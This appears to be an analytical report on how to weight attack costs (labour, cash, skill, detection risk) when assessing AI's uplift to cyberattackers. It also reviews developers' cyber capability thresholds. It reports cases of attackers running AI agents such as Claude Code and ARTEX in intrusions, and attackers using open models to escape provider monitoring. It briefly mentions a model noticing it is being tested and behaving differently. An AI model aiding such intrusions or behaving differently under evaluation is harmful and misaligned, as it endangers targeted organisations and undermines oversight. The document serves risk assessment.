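The time needed to turn a newly published flaw into an attack has also shrunk. In August 2026, researchers used AI to make working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, within a day. Four days later, an attacker who probably used AI targeted hundreds of organisations, OKdiario reports. Two decades ago, the McQueen model put the same interval at 5.8 days on average. The attacker took nearly that long, but the researchers' one day is a better guide to how long the work takes.

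The number of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix, is a rough indicator of weaponization as a whole. Google counted an average of 8 a month in 2025 and about 11 a month in 2026, including 22 in August. We would expect more zero-days if finding flaws had become easier, but the count doesn't measure cost, and August's high number may be due to chance.

### Attackers with little skill

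In October 2026 CrowdStrike described four previously unreported groups that had let AI agents make decisions and run commands in real intrusions between May and August. One got into at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina. Another broke into government bodies in two countries. A Russian-speaking group stole data about business customers from an American software company.

The remaining attacker is the most relevant to the skill threshold. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike rated this attacker the least skilled of the four, with limited knowledge of basic security. The attacker still got into government domains and private organisations, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and 819 sets of instructions that other people had published.

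kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, a Russian-language article on the same findings, reports that the attacker, whom it places in Indonesia, sometimes had to step in by hand to keep the model trying. Someone who didn't know that another attempt was worthwhile might have given up, so the attack still required some skill, though perhaps only persistence.

This single case is the best evidence so far that AI has lowered the skill threshold for some intrusions. CrowdStrike observed the outcome directly and judged the attacker's skill from the files they left behind. The uplift from AI is an inference from the outcome and that skill estimate, because nobody knows what this attacker could have done with ordinary tools. Badly maintained government websites were easy targets before AI agents existed, and Smeets thinks one hacking course is enough for an untargeted attack. It's also unclear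 how many equally unskilled people tried the same thing and failed, since failed attempts rarely leave this much evidence.

The published instructions complicate the case further, because experts may have written them and the attacker only had to copy them. By the earlier argument that the user's skill is what counts, the threshold has still fallen, but partly because of the people who wrote the instructions and not only because of the model.

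CrowdStrike says, with moderate confidence, that the cases may show agentic AI turning basic intrusions into a commodity. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports the company's stronger warning that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous within 12 months. CrowdStrike sells protection from these hackers, so it has a commercial interest in the forecast.

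The FBI, which has no product to sell, reached a similar view about ARTEX, a freely available AI network-testing tool that attackers have adopted. In a November 2026 alert, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the bureau wrote that the tool lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. But it gave no comparison to support this claim about skill, and one of the best-documented users of ARTEX is an experienced Chinese espionage group, active since 2021.

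Low skill also makes it harder to tell good AI output from bad. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, Help Net Security reports, and security staff had to check each one. Google describes a flood of exploits written by language models "that are claimed to work but don't". An expert can discard these quickly, but a novice may spend days on one or set off an alarm with it.

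### From wages to computing

The clearest example of computing replacing human labour is the use of ARTEX by the Chinese group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days from 17 October 2026. A person hacking by hand issues up to 40 commands an hour, but Meyers said the rate could exceed 1,500 with ARTEX.

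How successful the campaign was depends on what counts as a victim. CrowdStrike told reporters that about 140 targets were compromised, though it has only moderate confidence in some of those cases, and its own report confirms further activity inside nine organisations. The campaign therefore produced between roughly one and thirteen victims a day, and estimates of the labour per victim would differ more than fifteenfold. People also stayed involved, as the records include instructions in Chinese from an operator telling the agents what to do next.

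CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the campaign used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and another commercial language model. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, which someone has to pay for.

Help Net Security reports that criminal storefronts resell stolen access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. The table applies these prices to Vapor Panda's planning and to AISI's range. It assumes that every attempt at the range uses the full budget of 100 million tokens and that attempts continue until one succeeds.

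| Work | Tokens | At $0.10 per million | At $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at AISI's range | 100 million | $10 | $2,500 |
| One success by Claude Mythos Preview (6 in 10) | 167 million | $17 | $4,200 |
| One success by GPT-5.5 (3 in 10) | 333 million | $33 | $8,300 |
| Planning for one Vapor Panda intrusion | 1.4 billion | $140 | $35,000 |

AISI's 20 hours of human work would cost $300 at the Russian salary from the earlier section and $5,000 at Google DeepMind's. At the top token price, people would therefore be cheaper than either model for an attacker who can hire Russian professionals. For an attacker who pays Google's rates, Mythos Preview would be cheaper than a person, but GPT-5.5 would be more expensive. The cheapest tokens presumably come from weaker models that couldn't finish the range, so the third column is probably too optimistic.

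The software consultant's question of whether the model is worth its price therefore has no single answer. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated that, at the prices of the time, a human expert would do AISI's range more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview. The claim about reliability has since weakened, because a later version of the model finished six attempts in ten. The price comparison may well hold for anyone who pays full price for a frontier model, but it matters less to an attacker who can't find an expert at any wage.

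ARTEMIS, at $18 an hour, was cheaper than people, while an attempt at the range may be more expensive than people. Both results can be right because they differ in the model, the number of tokens and the wage. An assessor therefore has good reason to report the tokens and the hours separately before pricing either.

### Stolen computing

Some attackers steal access to AI when buying it is too expensive, and underground prices for that access more than doubled in 2026, according to Google findings reported in The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. The rising prices suggest that a shortage of computing, rather than of people, now limits some groups that use agents.

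Help Net Security reports that Mandiant dealt with several cases in 2026 in which fraudulent charges to victims passed $100,000 in a single day, and that in the worst cases the charges reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. CrowdStrike (2026) describes one campaign that made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

Those bills don't show what the attackers paid. A thief may pay almost nothing for stolen computing, but using it has an opportunity cost of at most the resale price, because the thief could sell the access instead. Weighting by the thief's outlay would make computing look free, and weighting by the victim's bill would make it look extremely expensive. The resale price is the most sensible of the three for weights because it's what the attacker gives up.

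Stealing AI access saves the attacker money but adds detection risk. A company that gets a bill for $100,000 will notice, and in one of Mandiant's cases the thieves made millions of requests in about 24 hours before somebody cancelled the stolen credentials. An assessment that counted only money would leave out this added risk.

### Quieter or louder

The reports disagree about whether AI makes attackers easier to catch. Google judged in November that current AI tools "trade stealth for velocity". They leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to detect, but Google expects them to become harder to detect as they improve. A person watching a network would probably notice 1,500 commands an hour.

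Other observations point the other way. The traffic in the six-hour campaign looked legitimate, according to SiliconANGLE. CrowdStrike's report for 2025 describes intrusions as blending into normal activity, although it doesn't separate those that used AI from those that didn't. Vapor Panda's operators also had the agents check which security software their targets were running, so at least some intruders who use AI care about staying hidden.

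These accounts could all be accurate, because an intrusion can be noticeable without being caught in time. Mynavi News reports CrowdStrike's finding that agents often reach their goal within an hour, so a defender can spot a noisy intrusion the next morning and still be too late to protect the data. In the invented intrusion, an agent that finished the phase inside the network in one day instead of 60 could be fifty times as noticeable per day and still face the same 30% chance of discovery. An assessor would need to know whether real agents are more or less than fifty times as noticeable, but Google's phrase is a judgment about traces and gives no probability.

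AI may also have changed how much an attacker loses by being discovered. If agents can rebuild a tool in a few hours, losing it matters less, and the expected loss can fall even when the chance of discovery rises. This should help criminals who value their tools mainly for the labour that went into them. It does little for a spy whose main worry is a diplomatic crisis. Spying campaigns do become public, as the Vapor Panda campaign, which reached foreign ministries on several continents, now has.

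AI adds one new way to get caught, because the company that runs a commercial model can monitor how attackers use it. Anthropic itself disrupted the 2025 espionage campaign, and Google disables the accounts and projects of attackers it finds using its services. Some groups seem to have noticed this risk. Google observed suspected activity by an alleged Chinese group that ran freely downloadable models, which no AI company monitors. Such models have generally been weaker than the best commercial ones, so attackers who use them to avoid detection probably give up some capability.

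As with older attacks, the record leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed. CrowdStrike learned about its four groups because they had left their files open on the internet, and Google found the autonomous system on a server exposed in the same way. Careful attackers don't leave their files exposed. CrowdStrike recorded about 45 attacks by agents in September 2026 and 126 in October. Some of that rise is probably real, and some may come from analysts getting better at recognising these attacks.

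The selection affects detection risk most, because that risk itself determines which cases get into the sample. It affects the other costs less, since an attacker who forgets to lock a server may still work at a typical speed and pay a typical price for tokens.

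## Choosing the cost measure when designing an assessment

Suppose a company tests two AI systems on the invented intrusion. One can do all the weaponization, and the other all the actions inside the network. The table shows how much of the intrusion each system covers.

| Share of the intrusion covered (invented figures) | Weaponization AI | Network AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour time | 40% | 35% |
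| Elapsed time | 27% | 40% |
| Cash outlay | 75% | 12.5% |
| Detection risk (exposure) | 0% | 76% |

If the company restricts any system that covers at least half of an intrusion, then with phases weighted by cash it would restrict the weaponization AI and release the network AI. It would do the opposite with phases weighted by detection risk, and would release both with phases weighted by labour or elapsed time.

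An AI can also cover a phase without saving all of its cost. The network AI covers 60 calendar days, but 25 of those are spent waiting, so it saves at most 35. It works where defenders are most likely to notice an intruder, but it lowers the chance of discovery only if it is quieter than a person.

### From test results to a cost score

Rodriguez and colleagues designed their framework at Google DeepMind to translate test results into changes in cost. It has four stages:

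1. Collect a "basket" of typical attacks. Theirs has seven kinds, including phishing, malware and attacks that use unknown flaws.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each kind of attack, partly with the expert survey.
3. Choose tests that show how far an AI system reduces the cost of those bottlenecks.
4. Run the tests and combine the results.

For the third stage, Rodriguez and colleagues suggest four metrics. Time to completion compares the AI's time with that of a person using ordinary tools. The success rate measures how reliably the AI does the task. The capability level required estimates how much expertise the user still needs, and scalability measures how well the AI can repeat the task on many targets.

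The fourth stage would combine the metrics into one "cost differential score" for the model. A higher score would mean that the model has more potential to change the economics of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues give no formula for the score and no score for the model they tested.

Time and success rate are easy to combine. Suppose weaponization takes a person 40 days and an AI system four, but the AI succeeds only once in five attempts. If failures take as long as successes and the attacker can tell them apart, each success takes the AI 20 days on average. The AI therefore halves the time, whereas comparing only time to completion would show a tenfold saving. The other two metrics don't fit into this calculation, because capability level is a rank and the value of scalability depends on how many targets the attacker has. Including them in a single score would require a rule for converting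 each of them to a common unit.

The metrics include time and skill but not cash, although cash was one of the costs in the survey that helped to identify the bottlenecks. An assessor could therefore choose a phase because it takes a lot of cash and then test only whether AI does it faster.

The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the model was Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges, with these success rates by type of task:

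| Type of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding discovery and attribution, and adapting) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% |

The model did best on operational security, which mostly concerns detection risk, a cost that the survey had not priced.

Suppose an assessor weighted these success rates by the survey's cost shares, using malware development for weaponization, information gathering for reconnaissance, operational security for installation and command and control, and vulnerability exploitation for the exploitation phase. The weighted average would be 23%. If the model had solved every operational security task instead of 40% of them, the average would have risen only to 31%, even though operational security might matter most to an attacker who fears discovery.

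The score also depends on which tasks represent each phase. Preparing an exploit is part of weaponization in the kill chain, and the vulnerability tasks included exploit development. If they represented weaponization instead of malware development, the score would fall from 23% to 12%. Neither figure estimates what an attacker would save, because solving a fifth of the challenges does not necessarily remove a fifth of the cost.

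SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Unveils Framework to Exploit AI’s Cyber Weaknesses* concluded from the low success rates that defenders should concentrate on the phases where attackers had probably had no help from AI. That advice goes out of date as quickly as the scores do. Exploiting vulnerabilities was the weakest area in 2025, but in November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

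### What the developers' thresholds refer to

AI companies publish capability thresholds at which they add safeguards or hold a model back. If a threshold refers to a particular cost, an assessment meant to inform the company's decision should measure that cost. The table paraphrases the current cyber levels in Google's framework and in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Level | What a model must do to reach it | Cost it refers to |
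|---|---|---|
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Labour time per attack |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Labour time and skill |

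Google's cyber level no longer refers to cost and doesn't mention an attacker, although its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons specifies "low to medium resourced actors". An assessor using the cyber level therefore has to decide whether help for a novice counts for more than help for a state.

OpenAI's High level is about scale, so the relevant weights are those for a campaign against many targets, where attackers can reuse their tools. At the Critical level, "without human intervention" means the attack takes almost no human labour, and a user who only has to give the model a high-level goal needs little skill. Neither level's definition includes money or detection risk.

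OpenAI's framework does consider cost when deciding which risks to track. A risk qualifies only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm with 2021 tools at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost. A large change in just one of these could be enough. Similarly, a model reaches the Critical level by meeting either of two conditions, so the conditions don't need weights.

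OpenAI has also described the High level in other ways. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* applies it to models that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws. The trade website TechInformed reports an alternative condition, meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into company or industrial networks. "Stealthy" refers to detection risk, which the framework's own wording of the level doesn't mention. A model that could run thousands of easily detected attacks might reach High under the framework but not clearly under this description. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives lower barriers to entry as an example of cyber risk, which suggests weighting by skill and perhaps money.

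OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the framework's levels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* explains that rating in nearly the same words as the 2025 framework.

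Anthropic publishes Risk Reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The two thresholds the company updated for its *Risk Report* (2026) concern the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, but vetted security professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The tiers depend on the user and the kind of work, not on the cost of an attack.

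Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage challenges, with five attempts at each, under different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the model completed none of the 50 attempts with the ordinary safeguards, 4 at the tier for defensive work and 34 at the tier for authorised attacks. An assessor who wants to know what a model could do should use the result from the tier for authorised attacks, but one who wants to know what it does for a particular attacker needs to say which safeguards that attacker faces, since getting access to the less restricted version is itself a cost.

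### How a mixed weight goes wrong

A mixed weight converts several costs into one number using a particular attacker's exchange rates, so it can lead an assessor to test the wrong phases when applied to a different attacker. In the invented intrusion, with labour at $1,000 a day and forty test runs to divide, weaponization gets 20 runs and actions inside the network get 11 if discovery costs the attacker nothing. If discovery costs $2 million, as it would for the espionage unit, weaponization gets 3 and actions inside the network get 26. An assessor who applied the first set of weights to the espionage unit would give half the runs to weaponization, which should get less than a tenth of them.

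A mixed weight can also show a large saving on a cost that doesn't limit the attacker. In the earlier example, the group that was short of cash could afford five intrusions a year and had 500 days to spare. If an AI system cuts the labour for each intrusion from 100 days to 10, the priced cost falls by 64%, from $140,000 to $50,000, but the group can still afford only five intrusions a year. If another system instead halves the cash each intrusion needs, the priced cost falls by only 14%, but the group can now carry out ten. A threshold set at a 50% reduction would flag the system that makes no difference to this group and miss the one that lets it carry out twice as many intrusions.

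Adding detection risk to the weight doesn't solve the problem if the tests have no defenders. The espionage unit's weights assign 26 runs to actions inside the network, mainly because discovery there is so likely and would do the unit so much harm. If nobody in the test is trying to find the intruder, those runs measure other aspects of the phase but not its detection risk.

Test scores can rise for reasons that would matter much less against a real defender. OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag challenges between August and November 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI pointed to the models' ability to work on their own for longer, which makes brute-force attacks more practical. Axios also quoted a comment that a defended environment would easily catch such attacks. Repeated automated attempts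 save the attacker labour, but each one may increase the risk of detection.

### A procedure

The six steps below would avoid most of these errors. Published guidance supports some of the steps, and the others are inferences from the arithmetic in earlier sections. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Name the attacker and the binding constraint. The Frontier Model Forum recommends detailed threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the phases of the attack and its likely impact, and that may identify the bottlenecks where AI could help. Golden Gate Institute adds that an advance in AI will greatly increase the number of attacks only if it helps with every rate-limiting step and helps defenders less. Reactions such as prosecution or retaliation must also not be what keeps the number down. Writing down how many days, how much cash, what skill and what chance of discovery each attacker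 can accept is an inference from this guidance.

2. Record the four costs separately. This step is partly from sources. Rodriguez and colleagues collected labour and expenses separately, although they published only combined figures. Adding the skill threshold and the chance of discovery is an inference. Every estimate should assume the same attacker, working at the same pace against the same level of defence.

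3. Recompute the weights under each cost. This is an inference, and it needs no new data. For attackers who reuse their tools, the assessor should also recompute the weights for a campaign of, say, ten or a hundred targets.

4. Keep a single score only where the ranking is stable. This step is also an inference. The assessor can vary the exchange rates over a plausible range and see which phases change places.

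5. Test with defenders present. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend test environments with realistic security controls and defenders who react. An assessor can count any attempt that the defenders discover as a failure, as the red team that imitated a cautious attacker did.

6. Report a profile, with one line for each cost. This is an inference, and it departs from the single cost differential score that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed.

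In the fourth step for the invented intrusion, suppose the price of a day can be anything from $120 to $2,000 and the criminal group loses 10 working days if it is discovered. Weaponization then ranks first and actions inside the network second at every price, while the other two phases swap places at about $213. The assessor can report which phases matter most to this group, but not their exact weights, because weaponization's share falls from 66% to 44% as the price rises. For the espionage unit, which would lose 2,000 days, actions inside the network rank first at every price. The leading phase therefore depends on the attacker but not on the price within this range, which is why the procedure starts by naming an attacker.

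Testing with defenders takes the most resources. If the true chance of detection is 30%, an assessor needs about 80 attempts to estimate it to within ten percentage points. Testing three levels of defence would take about 240 attempts, whereas AISI gave each model ten on its simulated network. Human attackers should face the same defenders, because otherwise the assessor can't tell whether the AI is easier or harder to detect than they are. The model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, which The Insider reports is a continuing concern at OpenAI. An assessor without the resources for all this could test one level of defence properly and report that the result applies only to that level.

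A profile for a free AI tool that does all the weaponization might look like this:

| Measure (invented figures) | Without the tool | With the tool | Attacker it matters to most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour time | 100 days | 60 days | Short of staff, with many targets |
| Elapsed time | 150 days | 110 days | Working to a deadline |
| Cash outlay | $40,000 | $10,000 | Short of cash |
| Highest skill threshold | Expert | Proficient | Without an expert |
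| Chance of discovery | 38% | 38% | Afraid of discovery |

The profile needs no exchange rates, so a reader who disagrees about the price of a day can still use it.

### When decision-makers want one number

A single score is easier to use than a five-row table when deciding whether to release a model, because it is simple to compare with a limit set in advance and to follow from one model to the next. It also makes it harder for a company to emphasise whichever row suits it, although the company could do much the same by choosing the weights after seeing the results.

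However, a yes-or-no decision needs a rule rather than a single weight. Before testing, a company could decide that a model crosses the threshold if it removes the binding constraint of any attacker on a published list. The "or" in OpenAI's Critical level works in a similar way. OpenAI also already bases its judgments on more than a score. In August 2026 it concluded from its tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical capabilities in its Astra model, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

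This kind of rule produces more false alarms. If a company checks five independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that the model has crossed the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. That rate seems acceptable if an alarm leads to more testing, but less so if it stops a release. The company could require a repeat test before acting.

If a report can contain only one number, the number of listed attackers that the AI system newly enables is probably better than a weighted score. In the earlier example with three attackers, an AI system that supplied expertise enabled one of them, and a free tool that did all the weaponization enabled two. "Two out of three" has a clear meaning, unlike a cost differential score of 23%. But the result depends on which attackers are listed. If the list included five more attackers who fear discovery, the same tool would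 enable two out of eight, so the company should publish the list and finalize it before testing.

### When time alone is enough

The best alternative to this procedure is to weight the phases by labour time alone. Days can be added together without converting them to prices or points, and the evidence on how AI has helped attackers is strongest for labour. OpenAI's High and Critical levels both depend on how much human work remains, so an assessment of either level loses relatively little by measuring only labour.

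Labour is also an adequate measure for some attackers. The criminal group's full costs, including discovery, put the phases in the same order as days of labour do whenever a day is worth more than about $213. At $1,000 a day, the shares are also fairly close, with 49% for weaponization instead of 40% and 30% for actions inside the network instead of 35%. An assessor concerned with skilled criminals who have many targets and little fear of discovery could skip the rest of the procedure with almost no loss of accuracy.

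Labour time gives the wrong answer for the espionage unit, and it can't show when an attacker lacks an expert or the cash for a tool. An assessor who can ask for only one estimate per phase should probably still ask for days of labour at a stated level of skill. The assessor could then catch the worst mistakes by asking three questions about the whole intrusion: what is the highest level of skill it needs, how much cash does it take, and could this attacker tolerate being discovered?
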